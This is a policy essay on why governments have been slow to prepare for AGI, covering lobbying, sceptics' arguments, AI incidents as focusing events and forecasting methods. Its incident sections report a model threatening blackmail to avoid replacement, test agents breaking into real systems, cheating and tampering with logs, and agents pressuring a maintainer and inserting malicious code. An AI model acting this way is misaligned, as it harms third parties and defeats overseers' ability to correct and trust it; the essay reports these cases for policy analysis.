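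The taboo weakened in 2023, when hundreds of researchers signed a statement, initiated by Krueger, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Experts still give officials conflicting answers. Machine Learning Times cites a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only one route to AGI, so someone who expected a new method to succeed soon could have given the same answer. A Lawfare article cites a survey in which researchers did not expect the chance of automating all human labour to reach 50% until the 2100s, and argues that even a delay in superintelligence changes which policies make sense. Both surveys predate AI's results of autumn 2026.

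Disagreement among experts is a weaker reason for waiting than it seems. Suppose half the experts an official trusts put p at 1% and the other half put it at 20%. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average of 10.5%, well above the break-even point of 4%. To justify waiting, the official would have to give the second group less than about 16% of the weight. Waiting for better evidence can still be sensible, but only if the evidence is likely to arrive in time to act on it.

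AGI is also hard to imagine. In written testimony to a House committee, Beall (2025) said that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial and military advantage and the other towards superintelligence. Americans understand the first because they have seen great powers compete before. The second gets less attention because it is unprecedented. If that is why governments neglect it, they are making a mistake, since a danger's novelty is very weak evidence of how likely it is.

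### Whom officials meet

Companies have many more opportunities than their critics to explain AI to officials. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry. The European Parliament was only somewhat more balanced. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered that year up to October. Industry and trade associations had 185 of them, about two-thirds, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022, while civil society groups had about one in ten. The busiest month was March, when two leading members proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

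All this contact is unlikely to have made officials less aware of powerful AI, since companies were keen to show what their models could do. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, recalled that OpenAI gave a presentation on ChatGPT's abilities, said it was doing all it could to ensure safety, and asked for "flexibility". The companies lobbied mainly against binding duties. Microsoft asked EU governments to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models not on the market. Meta sent them a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles, a level of detail few campaign groups could match.

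The final AI Act excludes some models that are not yet on the market, but the lobbying record does not show that Microsoft's request was the reason. France also wanted lighter duties, partly to help its own start-up Mistral, and the American government suggested that the experts checking models need only be "sufficiently" independent. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* describes a later report with a similar complaint about the code of practice for general-purpose models, that large technology companies enjoyed "structural advantages" early in the drafting.

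This kind of lobbying can raise an official's estimate of C without changing the estimate of p. Some of what companies say about costs is bound to be true, since they know best what a regulation would require of them. But a government that hears mostly from companies is still likely to overestimate the costs, and it could fairly easily avoid this by consulting other people too.

Lobbying can also increase attention to advanced AI in a form that suits the companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought the day after attending President Trump's 2025 inauguration. In it, Wang told the president that America "must win the AI war" and linked to a five-point plan. Such campaigns may be one reason some members of Congress care about AGI mainly as a race with China.

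Lobbying explains only part of the difference. Governments also have several aims, whereas a company can concentrate on building AGI. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby says that American policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and sustain innovation, and that these goals partly conflict. A government that gives AGI less weight than OpenAI does may simply be doing its job, which includes many things that OpenAI can ignore.

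### The case that companies overstate AGI

If companies exaggerate how near or how important AGI is, governments are right to discount what they say. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how such exaggeration could last for years. Ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at an unspecified future date, so nobody can check the promise now. Because AGI has no agreed definition, use or date, investors and officials can each read their own hopes into it, and companies can revise any of the three without admitting failure.

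Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital keeps this going. Venture investors fund companies that have no profits yet in the hope of enormous returns, so they value a grand, vague promise more than a modest, precise one. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, with AGI research as an explicit aim. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. That date is close enough to attract money and make regulation look like an obstacle, but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to it soon.

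This account shows that developers have a strong motive to exaggerate, but it can't show that they are wrong. It is also hard to test. Belsunces Gonçalves treats Altman's warnings to the US Senate and the investor Marc Andreessen's hostility to regulation as parts of the same process, so it is unclear what a developer could say that would count against the theory. The paper places a March 2023 open letter after a Senate hearing held that May, which weakens one of its main examples. Some predictions about AGI are also quite easy to check. The paper itself mentions Shane Legg's 2011 estimate, made when DeepMind was very new, of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

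Others share the suspicion. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in many debates about AI's effects. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) finds the excitement about AGI itself suspicious, especially because definitions of AGI range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superhuman life.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn worry that Washington pays too much attention to AGI. In a 2025 essay for Foreign Affairs, which Vandenbroeck reposted as *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, they cite senators' warnings and a congressional commission's call for an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They consider a race to AGI a poor basis for policy because nobody agrees on what would count as reaching it, and because the first to invent a technology has rarely captured all its benefits. A German engineer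 invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but cars became common only after decades of improvement, and the most prominent early leader was Ford, an American company that succeeded through better production. Horowitz and Kahn would rather the United States train civil servants to use AI, modernise government computers and help businesses adopt the technology, as they think China is doing.

They criticize rushing to build AGI first, not preparing for its arrival, and they say officials should not "abandon thinking about AGI". A government could follow all their advice on adoption and still draw up an emergency plan for AGI.

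Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest argument for a low p. They distinguish between AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products, and they expect product development and adoption to take decades even if methods improve suddenly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

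Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger of AI pursuing its own goals with catastrophic results "speculative", meaning that we don't yet know whether the risk is real. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. Research might similarly show that the true risk from misaligned AI is zero. But the comparison hardly supports ignoring the risk, since astronomers got their answer by continuing to observe YR4. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy.

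*Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, criticises several common beliefs, including that AI is intelligent and that its development is a race. It advises policymakers to say openly when a policy depends on an assumption and to ask whose interests the assumption serves. An official could apply this last test to any of these arguments. It doesn't favour the sceptics, because although the claim that AGI is imminent helps a developer raise money, the claim that it is far away helps a developer that wants no new rules and an official who wants to spend the budget on something else. The paper also recommends that governments act out the worst outcomes in exercises and plan for them.

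### What late 2026 adds

Some of the sceptics' claims have not held up. Horowitz and Kahn wrote that the most advanced language models still suffered from "shallow reasoning", as they had in 2022. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Anthropic's model Claude had helped to find the proof, which mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years and which shallow reasoning would not have produced. Understanding AI reported it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

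AI's success in mathematics is still uneven. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts containing solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Progress on roughly 9% of them is extraordinary for open research problems, but it is still a small share. Mathematics is also one of the fields where Narayanan and Kapoor's obstacles matter least, because a computer can check a proof without anyone building a product or persuading people to use it. Quick progress there therefore doesn't show that hospitals will change any faster.

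Ordinary office research is a better test of their view. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The models had to find the relevant context and use the right tools, which standard tests seldom require. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye think that ordinary benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they favour tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train models for the test.

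Less than a month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including newer ones, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. This supports the sceptics, because the same models do extremely well on standard tests. But the best score rose from GPT-6.2 Astra's 65% to Claude Fable 5.2's 82% in a few weeks, if Epoch's marking stayed the same. An official who dismissed AGI because of the October result would have had to reconsider by the end of November.

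OpenAI's figures about its own work are similarly mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents, working without help, finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks needed to run models for users. OpenAI benefits from appearing close to automating research, but the failures it disclosed make the figures more believable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the testing organisation METR, adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

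These figures also point to a weakness in the argument that adoption will be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use across society, and hospitals, courts and factories do adopt new technology slowly. But a developer can use its own model as soon as training ends. Udinmwen reports that some of OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. If the main danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research inside a company, a government may have decades to adjust to economic change but far less time to deal with loss of control. The AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting that AGI will arrive soon, has published a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that adoption will be slow and that AI progress has strict speed limits. No one can yet settle the disagreement about the wider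 economy, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers decades and dates only from 2025.

In 2021 an official could reasonably have put p below the break-even point, because the companies made grand claims but had weak products. In late 2026 the companies' motives are much the same, but the evidence no longer comes only from them. An official may still reject a particular company's date for AGI, doubt that the economy will change quickly, or oppose a costly measure such as a licensing scheme. None of these views justifies doing nothing, and the leading sceptics don't recommend it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

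## How AI incidents change what officials attend to

Officials may discount a company's statements about AGI, but they find it harder to ignore a model that has just broken into another company's computers. Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a neglected problem a "focusing event", and have studied why some disasters lead to new laws while others have little effect.

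John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how problems gain officials' attention in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He found that problems, remedies and political moods develop largely separately, so specialists may refine a remedy for years before officials worry about the problem it would solve. A new law becomes likely only when officials recognise a problem, a workable remedy is available and the political mood is favourable. Kingdon called this a policy window and warned that it soon closes. A plane crash can help open one, but seldom does so alone. It usually has to confirm a worry officials already had, or come soon after similar events.

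In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland tested the idea on hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, that does harm or points to greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time. The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989 is an example. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, so it already had draft laws to choose from, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

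An AI incident will therefore probably lead governments to prepare for AGI only if officials see it as evidence about powerful AI, not just about weak computer security, and someone can offer them a remedy. Following the activist Holly Elmore, the head of the French think tank CeSIA sets a stricter condition, that people must already believe such an event would show AI to be dangerous. For example, safety researchers had broadly agreed that catching a model faking obedience would be a reason to stop everything. When Anthropic published such a result, experts were arguing within days about whether it counted.

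### The House hearing of June 2025

Members of Congress raised AGI and loss of control at a hearing on AI and China before any model was known to have escaped, mainly in response to experiments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described one at the hearing (transcript in House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Anthropic had given its model Claude Opus 4 a job at a fictional company and let it read emails suggesting that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests, but he stressed that the situation was extreme and that nobody had seen this behavior in the real world.

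Several members asked good questions. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of a system and leave the world with an independent AGI to contain. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that automates AI research. Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

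Their bills were mostly about China. That same day Raja Krishnamoorthi and the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. Krishnamoorthi also said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. A regulator would probably struggle to enforce the first requirement without an agreed test for alignment. Meanwhile, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have removed some existing rules without necessarily replacing them.

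The committee exists to deal with competition from China, so its choice of bill is unsurprising. The choice also fits Kingdon's account, because a ban on Chinese models was ready to introduce, whereas the main remedy for loss of control was still a witness's suggestion. That witness, Mark Beall, whose testimony distinguished two races with China, asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test for loss of control. Another witness, Thomas Mahnken, warned that the United States could fail if its fears slowed it down and China overtook it.

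A real incident soon followed. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used the company's coding tool to attack businesses and government agencies, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Senators Hassan and Ernst responded by urging a federal office responsible for countering cyberattacks to keep coordinating with Congress. Their focus on hacking was sensible, since the AI had apparently done what its users wanted.

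### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so the company withheld many of the details. Within weeks, financial regulators and allied governments began to examine the danger to banks.

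On 13 May, 35 House members from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They asked for a plan to handle the large number of newly discovered flaws, early access to advanced models for trusted defenders, and help for hospitals, utilities and similar organisations that struggle to install fixes. They also asked for a briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45.

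CeSIA's head claims that Mythos helped in meetings with ministers' advisers, but only on cyberattacks and similar risks. Some advisers asked whether it was all hype. This is one advocate's memory of private meetings, many of them probably in France, so an American letter cannot confirm it, but the letter does show a similar pattern in Washington. It never mentions loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes. The emergencies it asks Cairncross to plan for all involve human misuse or unsafe access, such as someone stealing a model, a foreign rival copying it or a company releasing one with weak safeguards.

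The 35 members also looked beyond cyberattacks. They asked for a process to spot sudden jumps in what models can do, including in their ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and with AI research. They warned that models able to develop their successors could "materially shorten the time government and industry have to respond". This is close to the central worry about AGI, though they described it as a problem of security and speed.

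Ignorance is unlikely to explain the omission, since four of the signatories (Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi, Moran and Ro Khanna) had attended the 2025 hearing. The letter's addressee is responsible for cybersecurity, and 35 politicians could probably agree more easily on a request about software flaws than on one about machines escaping human control.

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), a senator asked the Treasury how it was protecting banks. Senate Democrats also wrote to the Department of Homeland Security to ask for a plan against AI-enabled hacking. CyberScoop quotes an attendee of a closed House briefing on Mythos as saying that members of both parties focused on preserving America's lead in AI, which "basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power". The same event could therefore make one politician worry about hackers and another about losing to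 China.

The White House was slower. Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that officials disagreed over how aggressive new regulations should be and had little time before President Trump's trip to China. The Commerce Department later took a much stronger step in June by requiring export licences for two of Anthropic's newer models, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

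Officials could easily understand Mythos as a cybersecurity problem because governments already had cyber agencies and software companies already knew how to report and fix flaws. Neither had a comparable agency or routine for loss of control of AI.

### The break-ins

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the details that Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, later gave senators. OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, including by interfering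 with logs.

Two more disclosures followed quickly. On 30 July Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into the computer systems of three real organisations during tests run by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected them. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents running on one of Anthropic's models had invented online identities and used them to pressure a person overseeing a software project. One agent had tried to insert malicious code into the project.

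These events fit Birkland's definition better than Mythos did, because they were sudden and had already done harm. They also came close together, which Kingdon thought important. But unlike an oil spill, a break-in by an AI model may stay secret unless the developer, the victim or a tester reports it. Anthropic took months to detect its own incidents, the earliest from April. Senator Andy Kim worried that many others might never become public. Officials can respond only to incidents they hear about, so a company that discloses its failures may attract more scrutiny than one that hides them.

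The first organised response in the House came from Democrats. On 10 August Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), 19 members in all, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings immediately and have the heads of the largest AI companies answer questions under oath. They feared the break-ins could be a warning of a much larger catastrophe, but they also devoted a paragraph to mass unemployment. Johnson signalled in September that the House would not act on AI before its six-week election recess.

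Twenty-two Democrats also sent Anthropic a much more technical letter about loss of control, though they did not use that phrase (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They asked whether the models had tried to avoid detection or shutdown, how often models had left their permitted environment in the past year, and which internal systems would let a model influence the training or testing of its successor. They also asked whether Anthropic would keep pursuing AI that could improve itself before better safeguards were in place.

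One of the members' questions shows an understanding of the subject. Anthropic had classified the incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures because the models believed that their internet access was simulated. The members replied that the evidence that the models believed this seemed to be their written reasoning, which Anthropic's earlier research had found often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had checked in any other way what the models believed.

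### From alarm to stalled bills

Attention became bipartisan in September. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate inquiries by lawmakers amid growing concern about AI "eluding human control". Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI and cited recent warnings of existential risk to support it.

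Warnings from insiders also contributed. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. LaCasse cites people close to the Senate negotiations who said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a new bipartisan safety bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, dates several new proposals to the week after employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out. This suggests the break-ins had more effect once insiders had explained what they might mean. But Congress is usually away in August, so some of this reaction might have come in September anyway.

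On 30 September, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told senators that models already deceive people knowingly while pursuing other goals. When asked how soon AI would communicate in ways people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had observed partly unintelligible reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

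The claim by CeSIA's head, made before these break-ins became public, therefore held up fairly well for Mythos, but by September it no longer described Congress. The main question about a model that finds flaws for its users is who will use it, but some officials asked whether a developer can control a model that leaves its test and hides what it has done.

Even so, they often justified their proposals by pointing to cyberattacks. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want federal testing for loss of control, yet they told congressional leaders that the break-ins had removed doubts about whether agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". This may have been a sensible way to win votes, but it could also lead colleagues to support a narrower law about network security and think they had dealt with the problem.

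By then, senators had many remedies to choose from but could not agree on one. The draft that Amy Klobuchar was negotiating with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune would have imposed a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for binding safety standards and independent audits, and insisted that states keep the right to go further. Hawley preferred to make companies pay for the damage their systems cause. This would encourage companies to prevent ordinary accidents, but it would do much less to prevent a disaster larger than any company could pay for.

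OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements, but Johnson warned against smothering innovation and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". By 16 September, the window for passing a law before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks later, a frustrated Cruz confirmed that he and Klobuchar had not agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

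At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner. The Senate did pass another of Warner's bills, on cybersecurity in health care (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). That bill may have had little to do with AI, but its passage is a small example of how much easier it is to legislate on a familiar danger.

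### The case for starting with demonstrated dangers

Officials with limited budgets could reasonably put cyberattacks first. The flaws that Mythos found were real, criminals could have exploited them within weeks, and software makers knew how to fix them. In the spring of 2026, loss of control was mostly a prediction supported by staged experiments, and nobody had a proven remedy. In September, Hobbhahn told senators that researchers still had no reliable way to monitor a model whose reasoning people cannot read. Cyberattacks therefore ranked higher on two factors in the earlier rule for when to prepare: the probability of harm and the share of it that a government could avert.

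Some of this work also helps with loss of control, because a model that escapes exploits many of the same weaknesses as a human intruder. At the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos gave the example of a water utility in the Mexican city of Monterrey. An attacker used AI to quickly try thousands of passwords, but failed because the utility had replaced the default ones. Replacing default passwords would also work against a model that attacked without being told to.

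The defence is weaker if officials stop there. Changing passwords and fixing software flaws won't help a government decide what to do if a developer can no longer stop a model running on the developer's own computers. Waiting for a demonstration is safe only if the first serious one is small enough to recover from and leaves time to act. The 2026 break-ins may have met both conditions, but the next incident may not. Hobbhahn called the break-ins "our warning shots" and said that people might not be so lucky next time.

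Laws written after a disaster may also be worse. Beall told the 2025 hearing that a lax approach to nuclear energy had potentially led to an accident, and then to an overcorrection in which the United States lost much of its nuclear power. High construction costs also contributed to that decline. But frightened legislators have less time to weigh their options, so there is a reason to draft good rules before a crisis even if officials will act only after it.

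### Governments left behind?

On 27 September 2026 the New York Times published *As A.I. Accelerates, Governments Are Increasingly Being Left Behind*. The article drew on more than 20 interviews and concluded that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking, according to a summary in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, told the newspaper that "there are no adults in this room".

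The article's American examples support Kingdon's point that attention alone is not enough. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bill to require safety tests, but it had made no progress five months later. Ted Lieu proposed a compulsory "kill switch" after the Hugging Face break-in but could not find enough support, although Solender reports that the insiders' warnings later revived interest. The chairman of the House committee responsible expected no vote until 2027.

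The EU already had the AI Act, but it exempts work done before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face break-in. The European Commission's AI safety unit had about 40 people. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gathered senior officials on 4 September to prepare a speech. AI dominated the agenda, but they had not decided whether to propose tougher rules.

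Governments have taken some action that counts against the article's bleak picture. California had recently passed laws on independent assessments of frontier models and on AI auditors, though the main provisions take effect only in 2028 and 2029. In November, the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators, posing as attackers, had obtained workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid from four leading chatbots, each in under 12 hours (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). The investigation was useful, although it concerned people misusing AI rather than loss of control.

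Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Trump's mention of guardrails is notable because he had called the danger a hoax in September. But Kornbluh reports that he also said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology, so it is unclear what he agreed to.

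Much of the other activity was talk. Ireland hosted an international AI summit on 14 October. The Irish Times (2026) described the questions raised by AI's acceleration as "potentially existential", but the summit also launched a month of events to promote European AI innovation. The Trump administration renamed its testing centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the renaming came with no new powers over developers.

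The midterm elections may matter more than any of these. Before the vote, House Democrats were planning that, if they won the chamber, they would create a select committee on AI with the power to compel testimony. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) suggests that the party's interest has outlasted the summer's incidents. Such a committee could question developers without waiting for another break-in, and have a bill ready when one happens.

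## Forecasting and monitoring progress towards AGI

Officials who learn about AI from break-ins learn late, since the first of Anthropic's was already months old when it became public. To prepare for AGI, a government has to find out sooner, and how much sooner depends on how quickly it can respond. A warning helps only if

W > D + A

A government can respond in time only if the lead time (the time between a usable warning and the event) is at least as long as the time officials need to decide what to do plus the time they need to do it. Suppose a government gets 12 months' warning of a dangerous system, spends eight months deciding how to respond, and then needs another eight to hire people and buy equipment. Its response will be four months late, even though the forecast was right.

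Early warnings are usually less reliable than late ones. An agency that acts on the first hint will sometimes waste money, and ministers may ignore its next warning, but if it waits for proof, it may have too little time left to respond. It should require stronger evidence for more disruptive responses. Weak evidence is enough for asking a company for its test results, since this imposes little burden, but closing a data centre would be hard to justify on that basis.

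### What officials need to know early

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published in April by the American think tank RAND, divides the arrival of AGI into three stages. First, an AGI system exists, probably only inside the company that made it. Next, people use it in products and workplaces. Finally, it measurably changes productivity, employment or the balance of power between countries. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

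A labour ministry can mostly wait for the last stage, since it can watch unemployment and adjust its training schemes. A security agency needs earlier warning, because a model that can help design a weapon is dangerous as soon as it exists. The agency therefore needs information from inside a handful of companies, especially about how much of their AI research is already done by AI. The RAND review considers this the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in abilities. Outsiders can only infer it from indirect evidence, and a company that publishes its own figure may attract regulators' attention while its rivals disclose nothing. OpenAI's November figures on its research agents were a start, and the review suggests that companies agree on common measurements, perhaps with government help.

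### What each forecasting method can do

In the most recent large survey of AI researchers covered by the RAND review, from 2023, the median answer was a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. For the question about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Employers would need time to adopt machines that could do every job, but a 69-year gap is so long that the wording of the questions probably explains part of it.

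The review defines high-level machine intelligence inconsistently. In one place the term means machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another it means machines doing most professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much easier. Language models drafted most of the review. The review reports that people had to correct inconsistent terminology in the drafts, and they may have missed this case.

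Surveys that repeat the same questions are useful for showing how specialists change their minds, but they are much worse at providing a date for AGI. Past forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked, although the evidence for this comes from a small set of predictions. Experts also have almost no record on AGI to judge them by. One of their few predictions that can already be checked concerns the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. About a year later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. The doubters did badly on this question, but a single result can't show whose judgement is better in general.

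Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine the predictions of many people and score them for accuracy. The median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasts on these platforms reflect news much faster than annual surveys and have a good record on precise, short-term questions. But a platform has to define exactly what counts as AGI, and a precise definition is usually narrower and easier to meet than the general idea, which makes the predicted dates earlier. On platforms where people bet real money, an investor in AI companies might also try to move the price. Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to AGI. In one tournament, forecasters with excellent records still disagreed substantially with specialists about AI's dangers after months of discussion.

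A third approach forecasts AGI from computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power would match the human brain and when developers would have it. Her median date was about 2050. With more recent data, the same kind of model gives dates around 2030. Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and found that the step from AI that helps researchers slightly to AI that replaces them might take only a few years. Building such models requires stating every assumption, so a sceptical official can see which one to reject. But the models are a weak basis for choosing a date, because updating the inputs can move the forecast by 20 years.

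Forecasts from all three methods have moved towards earlier dates. The methods are only partly independent, because forecasters read one another's work and react to the same new models. Their agreement therefore strengthens the evidence less than Sarma and colleagues think, since they treat the methods as independent.

### Trends and government tests

Forecasters also extrapolate from trends in what models can do. The testing organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is 12 hours, or 70 minutes at an 80% success rate.

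The RAND review recommends that governments choose observable signs that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks on its own. Two working weeks are 80 hours, or about 2.7 doublings from 12 hours. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time at four to four and a half months. At the faster rate, a model released about 11 months after Astra, in the summer of 2027, would reach two weeks. If officials instead required an 80% success rate, models would need about six doublings and reach two weeks in September 2028, assuming that this horizon doubles equally fast. The choice of success rate therefore moves the date by more than a year on the same trend.

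Another of the review's signs is that AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. The 46% that OpenAI reported for its agents isn't directly comparable, because it is a success rate on tasks of one length, and nobody knows what share of OpenAI's research those tasks represent. A government that adopted this sign without defining it could end up arguing about whether AI had already met it.

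Leading standard tests often stop distinguishing between models within two years because the best models get nearly everything right, and some questions leak into training data. The review recommends keeping questions secret, adding new ones often and using testers from outside the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already do some of this work. Government testers have no product to sell, and they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that a company may lack. They have also produced warnings, such as the UK institute's August report on agents with invented identities.

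Tests of finished models are more reliable than forecasts but give less lead time. If officials test a model shortly before its release, they learn what it can do before the public can use it, but perhaps months after the company's staff could use it. The European Commission has even less time because it has to wait until a model is on sale. Governments therefore need to see some test results during development. They also need results more than once a year. The annual International AI Safety Report needed two extra updates in late 2025 because its findings were going out of date.

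### The spread of forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project predicts some of the earliest dates. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This is an AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will meet a stricter standard than AGI before 2028, beating top human experts at virtually all tasks.

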